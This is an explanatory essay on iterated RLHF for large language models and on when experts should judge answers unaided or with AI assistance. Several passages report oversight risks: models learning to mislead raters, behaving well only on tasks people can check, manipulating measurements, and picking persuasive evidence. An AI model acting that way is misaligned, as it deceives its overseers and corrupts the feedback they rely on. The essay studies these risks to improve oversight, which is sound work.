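# Expert raters and AI assistance in iterated RLHF for very large language models

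## How iterated online RLHF works and who judges the answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and with that training alone it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and biased material. After this stage, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

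The language model in training is the *policy model*, and the model that scores its answers is the *reward model* (some papers call it a preference model). In *iterated online RLHF*, developers repeat the process in rounds, each time collecting new judgements of the policy model's current answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposed the procedure under that name and used judgements from ordinary crowdworkers. It is much less obvious who should judge the answers of more capable models.

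### One iteration

An iteration starts with a set of prompts. The policy model writes two answers to each, and a rater picks the better one. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow* that developers ask for comparisons because people often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. Many rating interfaces offer a graded scale, from slightly better to much better, but Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers generally reduce the rating to a choice between the two answers before training on it. He also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

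The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Only the difference between the two scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

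loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The formula uses the difference, 0.8, to put the probability that a rater picks A at 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If the rater picks B, it is −ln 0.31, about 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the rater's choice, so it is more than twice as large when the rater makes the less expected choice, B (0.69), as when the rater picks A (0.31).

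The loss does not depend on whether the rater was right. If B contains a dangerous error and the rater missed it, the larger correction pushes the reward model in the wrong direction. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but mistakes that raters share do not. If raters pick the better answer 70% of the time on some kind of comparison, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the better answer. At 50% the gap is zero, and at 40% it is about −0.41, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

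Next, developers train the policy model against the reward model, usually with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The quantity to maximise is the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

total reward = r(answer) − β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the policy model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy model's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Dong and colleagues give the exact optimum, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). If A and B were equally likely at the start and A scores 0.8 higher, an ideal optimiser writes A about 2.2 times as often as B with β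 = 1, and nearly 3,000 times as often with β = 0.1.

Developers have used values far below either of these. Bai and colleagues set the penalty coefficient at 0.001. The divergence in their runs typically stayed under 100, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they thought it might be wholly unnecessary. With a penalty that weak, developers have to protect against a faulty reward model mostly by stopping training in time and collecting new judgements.

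Then the loop repeats. In Bai and colleagues' version, developers mix the new comparisons with the old ones, train new reward models on the mixture, and train new policy models against those. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this is a slightly odd use of "online", which normally suggests continuous training of the same model, because each round produces a new one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, list the choices this leaves open: whether the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far or only the latest, whether to combine it with earlier reward models, and whether the policy model restarts from its original state or carries on from the last round. Rounds can also be very short. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update the reward and policy models incrementally as each new choice comes in.

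### Why old judgements go stale

The comparisons in the first iteration cover answers that the policy model gave before training, and training changes its answers. Suppose early answers to medical questions are often rambling or off the point. Comparisons among them teach the reward model to score clear, relevant answers highly. After training, nearly every answer is clear and relevant, and the remaining difference between good and bad answers may be whether a dose suits a patient with kidney disease. The reward model still scores these answers, although the old comparisons contain almost no information about that difference.

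*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, explains that the untrained model's answers are mostly poor, so the reward model has seen few good ones. Its scores therefore become unreliable at the high end, which is where training takes the policy model. To show how much training changes the policy model, Dong and colleagues cite runs by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one was above e^25. The ratio is so large because an answer's probability is a product over all its words. Spread over 200 words, it comes to a rise of about 13% per word.

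Data from the current policy model is called *on-policy*. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term a little loosely, to include answers from the current family of models as well as the latest version. He says the assumption that on-policy data works best is important but not well documented.

A stale reward model is worse than an ordinary gap in the data because training pushes the policy model towards whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates. *Over-optimisation* is training so far against a reward model that the scores it gives rise while true quality falls. True quality usually improves at first, before it starts to fall.

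Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive a rough condition for when that happens. An answer's *advantage* is the amount by which its reward-model score exceeds the average for the same prompt. To a first approximation, one training step changes the expert's average score by an amount proportional to the average of (expert's score × advantage) over the policy model's current answers. So a step helps as long as the expert and the reward model agree on balance about which of the current answers are better than average, whether or not they agreed on earlier ones. The approximation is loose. In some of Ye and Benton's runs, the expert's score fell while its correlation with the advantage was still positive (their "expert" was a stronger language model standing in for a person). Their version of the loop trains until the expert's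 score starts to drop, which signals over-optimisation, then pauses to collect written expert feedback and update the reward model before training resumes.

The reward model's own score cannot reveal over-optimisation, since it rises whether or not the answers improve. People can check for it directly by comparing snapshots of the policy model from different points in training, but this is slow and expensive. As a cheaper check, Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and watched for the point where the two disagreed about a policy model trained against only one of them. As they acknowledged, this misses any fault that both halves share, such as a mistake that all the raters make.

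Fresh comparisons reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues simulated four iterations with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. The gap between score and quality narrowed, but the gains mostly flattened after three iterations, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design they tested.

### Four sources of judgement

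The loop runs in the same way whoever makes the comparisons, or whatever makes them.

Crowdworkers are people who do paid rating tasks without any qualification in the subject. Many are available, they work quickly, and their opinions on everyday requests are close to what the developer wants to know. They are not hired to verify anything difficult. Bai and colleagues, for example, did not expect theirs to do much fact-checking.

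An expert rater is qualified in the subject of the answer, such as a pharmacist judging an answer about drug interactions. The value of that qualification depends on what is being judged. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes cases where raters extend the designers' own views, cases where they provide evidence about facts, and cases where they have authority as representatives of the public. Expertise matters for evidence about facts, but it gives the pharmacist no special standing on how blunt a chatbot should be, where a representative sample of the public might have a better claim. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task along these lines so that different people can judge accuracy and tone. That seems right for expert rating in particular, since developers would otherwise pay specialist rates for opinions on style.

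In *AI-assisted expert evaluation*, the expert still gives the final judgement, but only after seeing evidence, critiques or suggested ratings from an AI system.

With *AI feedback*, an AI system, rather than a person, makes each comparison. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that this costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. It reports that human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those of a baseline model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. Most people can judge summaries of online posts for themselves, so this result is weak evidence about how well AI feedback works for specialist answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a general trade-off between human labels, which are expensive and often out of date with the model, and machine labels, which can be brittle or exploitable.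 How developers mix the two is mostly unknown outside the companies, and Lambert writes that nobody has published the balance for the latest models.

### What an assistant can show a rater

"AI assistance" covers some very different arrangements. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built at Google DeepMind that checks whether a sentence is true. It breaks the sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, picks out quotations, writes out its reasoning, and rates the claims and the sentence. A developer can show raters the output of any of these stages and hide the others. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and took the most common rating. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating, so if 40 of 50 valid runs agreed, the confidence would be 0.8.

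| Form of assistance | What the rater gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected evidence | Sources and quotations, with no conclusion | The rater, who has to work out what the evidence implies |
| Written reasoning | An argument from the evidence towards a verdict | The rater, with a conclusion already in view |
| Critique | A list of alleged faults in the answer | The rater, who checks whether each fault is real |
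| Debate | Opposing AI arguments about the answer | The rater, acting as judge |
| Suggested rating | A verdict to accept or overrule | The rater formally; the assistant in practice, if the rater rarely overrules it |
| Confidence score | A number attached to the suggested rating | The rater, who decides how much weight to give it |
| Routing by confidence | Only the cases where the AI system's confidence is low | The AI system above a set threshold, the rater below it |

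The last row is, strictly speaking, a division of labour, which Jain and colleagues treat separately as hybridization. An AI gives the feedback above the threshold, and a person judges the rest, with or without an assistant. The rows near the top leave the rater more work. The suggested rating saves the most effort but carries the most obvious risk of *over-reliance*, where a rater accepts the assistant's view when it is wrong.

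### What changes when the policy model is very large

For the purpose of choosing raters, a policy model is *very large* if it is capable enough that ordinary raters cannot reliably judge its answers. Parameter count alone does not determine this, since a model with a huge number of parameters can still write poems that anyone can assess.

Some answers contain errors that only a specialist would notice. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) presents an experimental design based on tasks where human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current general AI systems fail. A crowdworker comparing two fluent legal memos, for example, may be unable to tell that one cites a rule that does not apply. Their choice then rewards qualities they can see, such as length or a confident tone.

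Answers can also be hard to judge because checking them takes too long. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, argues that people who think about supervising advanced AI focus too much on actions that no human could ever understand. In his view, the more central case is one where a person could judge any single action after a long investigation, but there isn't time to investigate every action that way. An example from the discussion under his post is an AI system that changes some software. To judge the change and rule out a planted security hole, a reviewer may need to understand parts of the existing code, the tests the system added and the purpose of the change, and may have to read through everything the system did along the way.

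Anthropic's 2022 programme collected 22,000 comparisons from its online models in about five weeks. If an expert took two hours to check each of the two answers in a comparison, that many comparisons would take 88,000 hours, or 440 experts working full time for the same five weeks. Developers cannot always hire such people at short notice, and Lambert reports that they have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Slow judgements also make online training work worse, because the labels arrive late. But Shlegeris raises the possibility that, if larger models learn more from each example, the best strategy might be to buy many fewer and much more expensive labels than developers do today.

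Researchers at AI companies have long expected that they would eventually need AI help with evaluation. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said developers can pay people to judge today's tasks, but this will stop working at some point. He pointed to AI systems that help with the supervision. OpenAI's *Our Approach to Alignment Research* also describes training models to assist human evaluation. It includes a plan for a set of coding tasks, chosen because people find them very hard to evaluate reliably without assistance.

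The two-stage proposal bases a schedule for iterated online RLHF on this expectation. Qualified experts judge the policy model's answers unaided in the early iterations and with help from an AI assistant in later ones, where they still make the final decision. No published study appears to have run the whole schedule with human experts, so most of the evidence on it is indirect.

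## The argument for unaided experts first and assisted experts later

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) seems to contain the earliest explicit statement of this order, in a DeepMind proposal called recursive reward modelling. In step 1, a user judges an AI agent's behaviour without help, and developers train agent A₁ on those judgements. In each later step, the previous agent helps the user judge the new one. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would take far too long to read every draft, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. The scheme depends on such jobs being easier than writing a novel, and it assumes that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues credit a related idea, iterated amplification, to Christiano and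 colleagues.

The 2018 version differs from the two-stage proposal in that the person giving feedback is just "the user", with no qualification in the subject. Each step also trains a separate agent on a broader task, whereas the rounds of iterated online RLHF cover much the same tasks each time. Leike and colleagues thought it might make more sense in practice to train all the agents jointly, so that each assistant learns on the kind of work it will have to check, though this would mostly remove the order of the steps.

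Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, separated the stages more clearly. People can evaluate level one tasks reliably, so ordinary RLHF is enough for those. They need an assistant to evaluate level two tasks, and that assistant trains only on tasks that people can evaluate. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) likewise has the first agent learn from human feedback alone. The idea of using expert raters comes from other work, such as Ye and Benton's attempt to get more use out of scarce expert judgements in iterated online RLHF. The whole schedule combines these separate arguments, and nobody appears to have published it as a single plan.

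Leike's levels sort tasks by whether a person can judge them, while the schedule sorts them by iteration, so the two match only if answers become harder to judge as training goes on. They probably do to some extent, since training removes the obvious faults first. But a very large policy model may write answers in the first iteration that experts already struggle to check, and an easy question will still be easy in the tenth. When someone in Leike's audience described trusting a whole system before using it as an assistant, Leike replied that developers could also decide task by task. That seems more sensible than switching to assisted experts for every task at once.

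### Why start without an assistant

Someone has to teach the assistant what a good evaluation looks like. OpenAI, for example, used supervised learning to train models to critique summaries before giving the critiques to raters. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a later assistant that learned to find bugs in code from examples people made by inserting bugs into answers and documenting each one. Pharmacists might need to do similar work for an assistant that checks advice on drug interactions.

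This supports early expert involvement, but not quite in the form the schedule suggests. A record that a pharmacist chose answer B over answer A doesn't explain what was wrong with A. If developers want the unaided stage to produce an assistant, they should ask experts to write down the faults they find, which takes longer. The notes may be worth having anyway, because in Ye and Benton's simulations, reward models that learned only from the expert's scores were much less robust than those that also learned from written feedback.

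Early mistakes may also last, since developers may keep training on the old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues found that pooling the comparisons from every iteration worked better than using only the latest ones or taking a sample from each iteration. If each iteration adds the same number of comparisons, a quarter of the pooled data in the fourth iteration still comes from the first.

Later data can outweigh early rating mistakes, as long as the later rounds contain the same kind of comparison. Suppose first-round raters pick the better answer only 40% of the time on some kind of comparison, and raters in the next three rounds pick it 80% of the time. The pooled figure is 70%, so the reward model scores the better answer about 0.85 higher, instead of the 1.39 it would learn from the later rounds alone. But the later rounds may not contain the same kind of comparison. If the first reward model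 favours a fault strongly enough, the policy model may put it in nearly every answer. Both answers in each pair would then have the fault, and the rater's choice would provide no information about it.

Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that developers can limit the lasting effects of early mistakes. The policy model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation when they continued training it from the previous round, but did much better when they restarted from the original model each round and pooled the data. They didn't test early labelling mistakes directly, because the same larger reward model supplied the labels in every round. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had left open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. They suggested that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for errors, might dampen these mistakes.

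The argument I find hardest to dismiss is about measurement.

Developers need a baseline to tell whether assistance improves judgements. If an expert follows an assistant that has missed an error, their agreement will look like accuracy. OpenAI's critique experiment addressed this by showing some raters eight AI-written critiques of each summary and giving a control group none.

Developers can also test whether assistance helps without using unaided labels as the standard. In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended planting flaws. Developers take a real answer, introduce a subtle fault, and randomly show evaluators either the original or the altered version. Some evaluators have the assistant and some don't, and the developers count how often each group finds the fault. They need to know only that the altered answer is worse than the original, not whether the original was good. Making the faults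 natural is difficult. If an AI system plants them, an AI assistant may recognise the style of the alteration without being any better at finding ordinary mistakes.

Unaided experts are an imperfect standard too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methodology sections gave no figures for agreement between raters. Leike put agreement between labellers on OpenAI's tasks at around 70–80% in his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If two raters make independent errors and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 70–80% would then imply accuracy of about 82–89%. If the raters share mistakes, their accuracy could be much lower at the same level of agreement.

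The measurement argument also supports some unaided rating after the early stage. A check on first-round answers shows only how well assistance works on those answers, and the policy model soon starts writing different ones. Developers would need to keep running an *unassisted audit*, in which experts judge a sample of answers without AI help, for as long as they rely on the assistant.

### Where cheaper raters or an existing assistant might do

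Expert time may be worth least at the start. If the first answers are often rambling or irrelevant, a crowdworker can spot that as well as a specialist. Later answers differ in subtler ways, and developers have recorded reward models becoming less accurate as the answers improve. On this view, developers should use cheap raters first and save the experts for later. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) gives some support for mixing the two, because the best split between cheap and expensive labels depended on the budget.

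This argument is good for a model whose early answers are visibly bad. It is weaker for a very large policy model, which may write fluent answers from the first round that contain errors only expertise would reliably catch. Crowdworkers would miss many of those errors, and collecting more labels won't correct mistakes that crowdworkers have in common. To check for this fairly cheaply, a developer could ask experts to rejudge a few hundred of the crowdworkers' comparisons. If the experts mostly agree with the crowdworkers, there is little reason to pay experts for the rest of the round.

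The other objection is that a capable assistant may already exist. In 2018, developers would have had to build one. By 2022, OpenAI could list models that wrote chapter summaries to help people judge summaries of whole books, and models that searched the web and supplied quotations to help people check facts. In his 2023 talk, Leike raised the option of simply giving raters an existing dialogue assistant. He didn't reject the idea, but said developers would need to measure whether it helped more than a purpose-built critic.

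Older evidence gives some reason for caution. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that after training on AI feedback, people preferred a model's answers more often, but the answers were somewhat worse because the AI labellers could not check every detail. It predicts that switching to GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, would only partly fix this. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the prediction is weak evidence of how much a current assistant would miss.

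The existing-assistant objection seems right about training. A developer with a strong model from the previous generation can use it to help raters without first collecting several rounds of expert labels. The developer still needs to check whether that help works on the subject and answers being rated. An earlier model from the same company may also have the same blind spots as the policy model, because the two may share training data and methods. The remaining argument for unaided experts is mostly that they can check the assistant, which takes far fewer labels than training a reward model.

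### Is the check circular?

David Krueger, a co-author of the 2018 paper, later questioned whether this kind of scheme can get started. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Developers argue that a system is safe because the assistant that helped judge it was safe, but nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant. The 2018 paper had compared its scheme to proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves the first case and then proves that each case guarantees the next, and in those terms Krueger's objection was that the first case is missing.

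Unaided experts are the natural starting point for tasks they are able to judge, because their judgements don't depend on any assistant. Moving on to tasks where they need assistance is harder, because an assistant that performs well on answers experts can check may not perform well on answers they can't. Leike acknowledged that it is difficult to know when to trust such an assistant, and worried that a system might learn to tell which tasks people could check and behave well only on those.

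If an assistant points to a line of code and gives an input that makes it fail, the expert can test the claim without trusting the assistant, which removes much of the circularity. The circularity remains when the assistant reports nothing, because the expert cannot tell whether the answer is sound or the assistant missed a fault. Leike's essay also concedes that judging work can be harder than producing it when someone has deliberately hidden a flaw. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

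Leike's preferred safeguard is to have people evaluate each piece of assistance separately before using it to evaluate the larger task, so that the final evaluation can be traced back to human judgement. Krueger suggested a more conservative approach: collect both unaided and AI-assisted judgements, and deploy a system only if both indicate that it is safe. The same approach could work for training labels, with disagreements going to another expert, although every answer would need two judgements.

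A commenter replied to Krueger that the alternative might be worse. If developers keep building more capable models but train them only on tasks with measurable outcomes, those models may become very good at manipulating the measurements. Krueger thought this view reasonable. The concern is a reason to work on assisted evaluation, but it doesn't supply the first case he said was missing.

Even if unaided experts do supply it, they may not be able to for long. Leike pointed out in 2024 that developers can check ordinary raters by paying more skilled people for better labels, but that they will eventually run out of better people to pay. The unassisted audit would then stop working when the policy model was hardest to judge.

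As replacements, Leike proposed planted flaws, tests based on real outcomes, and models trained to slip subtle faults past the evaluators. He also discussed training a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the hope that it would generalise beyond the weaker model's mistakes. This worked to some extent on standard language tasks, but on reward modelling the strong model barely outperformed its weak supervisor, which is discouraging for plans to rely on a few imperfect human labels. Leike added that the comparison is only an analogy, because people differ from small models.

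Questions of value may be an exception. *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight* argues that people are by definition more accurate about what people want, so developers will always need to consult them, though a commenter disagreed. Even if the argument is right, it applies to only part of an expert's job. For example, a patient's wishes may settle which treatment is preferable, but not whether a dose is toxic.

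### What an expert hour buys

Shlegeris's point that time is usually the limit is some reason to think experts will remain useful for longer than this suggests. He expects that early transformative AI systems won't be very much smarter than people, so a developer that spent its whole budget examining one of their dangerous actions would probably understand it. In practice, the amount it can spend on each action determines how subtle a problem it can catch. He therefore thinks the purpose of assisted oversight is to get better judgements for a given cost, or equally good ones for less. The distinction between making oversight cheaper and making it possible disappears for actions so subtle that even the whole budget would not be enough.

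Shlegeris separates two ways in which oversight of a given quality can fall short: *throughput* can be too low, so that the budget buys too few labels, or *latency* can be too high, so that the labels arrive too late. Assistance that speeds up each judgement can help with either, but a developer has to choose between collecting more labels in the same time and collecting the same number sooner. Getting labels sooner matters more when the policy model keeps changing while the raters work, because the comparisons become outdated.

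This example illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. A developer has 3,000 expert hours. An unaided label takes 2 hours and is right 90% of the time, while an assisted one takes 40 minutes. The developer can therefore collect 1,500 unaided labels or 4,500 assisted ones. How accurate must the assisted labels be for the trade to be worthwhile?

Suppose that the comparisons are near-ties, where careful experts would choose A slightly more than half the time, say with probability ½ + d. If each recorded label matches the careful verdict with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability of a recorded choice of A is:

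½ + (2p − 1) × d

Errors shrink the signal by a factor of 2p − 1, while the random variation in each label hardly changes. The useful information in n labels is therefore proportional to:

n × (2p − 1)²

For the unaided labels, this is 1,500 × 0.8², or 960. The assisted labels match that when 4,500 × (2p − 1)² = 960, or when p is about 73%.

| Labels | Number | Accuracy | Information (n × (2p − 1)²) |
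|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1,500 | 90% | 960 |
| Assisted | 4,500 | 70% | 720 |
| Assisted | 4,500 | 73% | about 950 |
| Assisted | 4,500 | 80% | 1,620 |
| Assisted | 4,500 | 90% | 2,880 |

More generally, assistance pays when:

2pₐ − 1 > (2pᵤ − 1) × √(tₐ / tᵤ)

Here pₐ and pᵤ are the assisted and unaided accuracies, and tₐ and tᵤ are the times per label. The accuracy that assisted labels need falls as answers get harder to judge. If unaided accuracy drops from 90% to 75% and the times stay the same, assisted labels need to be only about 64% accurate. If unaided accuracy stays at 90% but each unaided judgement takes 6 hours, they need to be about 63% accurate. This falling requirement is the best quantitative reason for using more assistance in later iterations.

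It is not a reason to avoid assistance in the first stage. An existing assistant might well raise experts' accuracy above 73% straight away, in which case the unaided stage would waste most of the budget. But the developer doesn't yet know how accurate assisted experts would be.

### When raters share the assistant's mistakes

The calculation also depends heavily on experts making independent errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and describes AI feedback as the reverse. This understates human bias, since people can share biases too. But having one assistant advise every expert could easily turn scattered mistakes into a consistent one, and OpenAI warned in 2022 that assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

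Suppose assisted labels are 85% accurate, well above the bar. The formula gives them 2,205 units of information, more than twice the unaided total. Now suppose all the errors fall on one kind of comparison, in which the worse answer cites a real study that doesn't support its claim. The assistant confirms that the study exists and marks the claim as supported, and the experts accept this. If such comparisons make up 15% of the total, the developer gets 675 labels on them, all wrong. With unaided experts, it would get 225, of which about 202 would be right.

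The reward model then learns to score misleading citations highly, and the policy model learns to write more of them. Extra labels reinforce this. The formula does not reveal the problem even if the developer applies it to these comparisons separately, because squaring removes the sign, so an accuracy of 0% gives the same result as 100%. Training can also create new errors of this kind, since it rewards any answer that raters wrongly approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies that effect.

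Much smaller biases matter too. If every label bears on one question, such as whether experts prefer longer answers, and careful experts would split almost evenly, the standard error of the measured share is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,500 labels and 0.75 with 4,500. If assistance shifts choices towards longer answers by just over 1 point, it cancels the whole benefit of tripling the number of labels, and the total error is as large as it was without assistance.

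The switch to assisted experts should therefore wait until assisted labels pass the cost and accuracy test on the current policy model's answers and are not much worse than unaided labels on any kind of error that matters. An average accuracy figure is enough only for the first condition.

In the example, a developer could start with 200 comparisons, each judged by one expert without help and by another with the assistant. This would take about 530 of the 3,000 hours, and the labels could still be used for training. If errors were independent and unaided accuracy was 90%, the two experts would agree about 68% of the time if assisted accuracy was 73% and 82% of the time if it was 90%. A sample of 200 is large enough to distinguish these two agreement rates but too small to test for rare faults, since a fault present in 2% of comparisons would appear only about four times. Planted flaws are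 a better test for rare faults. Repeating the full audit in five iterations would take nearly 2,700 hours, so later audits would have to be smaller or concentrate on the answers where earlier audits found problems.

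## What developers' training records show

Few developers have published figures on how raters' judgements change from one round to the next. Bai and colleagues' 2022 programme at Anthropic probably still provides the most useful record, although its models are now several generations old and its raters were crowdworkers.

### Anthropic's 2022 programme

The policy models had 52 billion parameters, and crowdworkers judged their answers in three phases. In the first, the only model available was one Anthropic had trained to behave as if it had just read examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. In the second, Anthropic used *rejection sampling*, in which the model wrote several answers, usually 16, and a reward model picked the best ones for the crowdworkers to compare. In the third, the online phase, crowdworkers compared answers from RLHF models that Anthropic updated roughly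 weekly for about five weeks.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | 22,000 | 67% |

Crowdworkers also made 44,000 comparisons while trying to provoke harmful answers, but none during the online phase, so the evidence for iterating covers only helpfulness.

Accuracy here is how often the reward model predicted the crowdworker's choice on comparisons it had not trained on. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if every pair in a dataset had the same score gap, a gap of about 1.05 would give 74% accuracy and a gap of about 0.71 would give 67%, so narrower gaps could explain the whole decline. But the crowdworkers may have judged the later answers less reliably, which would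 also lower accuracy. The reward model also had fewer excellent answers to learn from.

The crowdworkers' accuracy is hard to estimate. When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers would then be right 63% of the time if the researchers were always right, or about 75% of the time if both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors. The agreement rate has a sampling error of about 5 points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. All the sampled comparisons came from the first two phases, so the two groups' agreement on the online models' answers is unknown.

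Anthropic looked at the roughly 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations. It hired other workers through the freelance site Upwork. It did not choose workers for the accuracy of their labels. Of the 28 selected workers who answered a survey, 16 had a college degree and four had a graduate or professional degree. Workers chose their own conversation topics, so they might judge answers outside the fields they had studied.

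Having several people judge each pair is a cheaper alternative to using experts. Coyne lists combining their judgements as a standard step in RLHF. A majority vote of three independent raters, each 75% accurate, would be right about 84% of the time. But voting wouldn't correct errors that all three miss. Anthropic also found it hard to check raters against each other. When its crowdworkers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A developer that screened experts this way might drop the ones who asked the hardest questions.

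### The equal-sized comparison

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to earlier ones. But the online models had also trained on about 20% more data, with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained two policy models with identical settings. One used a reward model trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used a reward model trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three phases, to keep the totals the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy model whose reward model had learned from all three phases.

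This is good evidence that comparisons of only early answers are less useful than the same number of comparisons spread over early and later answers. It is weaker evidence that the online data in particular helped, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling and there was no third run without the online comparisons.

The rater pool had also changed. Bai and colleagues thought the crowdworkers had probably improved over the project, and had sent the selected workers suggestions for more advanced conversations partway through. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better judgements or more interesting prompts. During the online phase, some workers could also edit an answer and have the edited version recorded as the better one, but this affected less than 10% of the online data.

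The experiment supports the "iterated" part of the two-stage proposal but does not show which kind of rater to use, because it did not compare experts with crowdworkers or assisted raters with unaided ones. Crowdworkers also judged which policy model was better at the end, so the experiment would have missed any improvement or decline they couldn't see.

There were things the raters couldn't see or didn't check. They often preferred answers with broken web links. They also preferred the final model's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against taking this result at face value. In one of the paper's examples, the writer and the model explain the origin of the word "gaol" with equal confidence but trace it to different medieval Latin words. A rater who doesn't know which is right has to choose based on something else, such as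 style.

The reward models had a similar weakness. A test written by researchers compared an "I don't know" answer to a question about American presidential elections with a detailed explanation that contained several mistakes, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models scored the detailed answer much higher. That answer was unlike the model-written ones they had trained on, so the test may exaggerate how often they failed in practice. Still, Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback stops penalising errors once they become subtle enough, which is the main reason for using experts.

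### Who judged answers at OpenAI

OpenAI had already given raters a form of AI assistance the year before. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model had to support its answers with quotations from web pages, which raters used to judge accuracy.

The raters were 56 contractors hired through Upwork and the data company Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and all had passed a paid trial in which the researchers checked their work by hand. They spent about 10 minutes on each comparison, or about 3,600 hours on roughly 21,500 comparisons. The raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. A neutral rating paired with a non-neutral one counted as half an agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable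 with Anthropic's 63%.

Here AI assistance replaced expertise. Nakano and colleagues thought that checking an answer without references often required an expert, even with a search engine. They had contractors judge whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference, without requiring independent research, which would have been difficult and subjective. A graduate in any subject can often make such judgments, at least when the source is readable.

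The model being judged also chose the evidence, so training rewards it for finding quotations that convince raters, even if other sources disagree. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this problem in the model's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, and they expected it to get worse with more capable models. They suggested training models to find evidence on both sides. The researchers didn't directly test whether the model produced fewer subtle fabrications, because contractors had trouble spotting them.

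*WebGPT* also suggests that collecting more detail with each expert judgement may not improve the reward model. The contractors could mark how well the evidence supported each claim, and they rated the answers on several separate qualities. Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model to predict some of this extra information, but its accuracy did not improve significantly, and they used only the overall rating. Written explanations of faults may be more useful than these structured marks, as they were in Ye and Benton's simulations with an AI "expert", but developers should test this before they pay specialists to write detailed notes.

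*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the raters behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The prompts came mostly from customers, and about 46% of those used for the reward model asked for open-ended writing, such as a short story. Specialist knowledge is less useful for such writing than for legal or medical questions.

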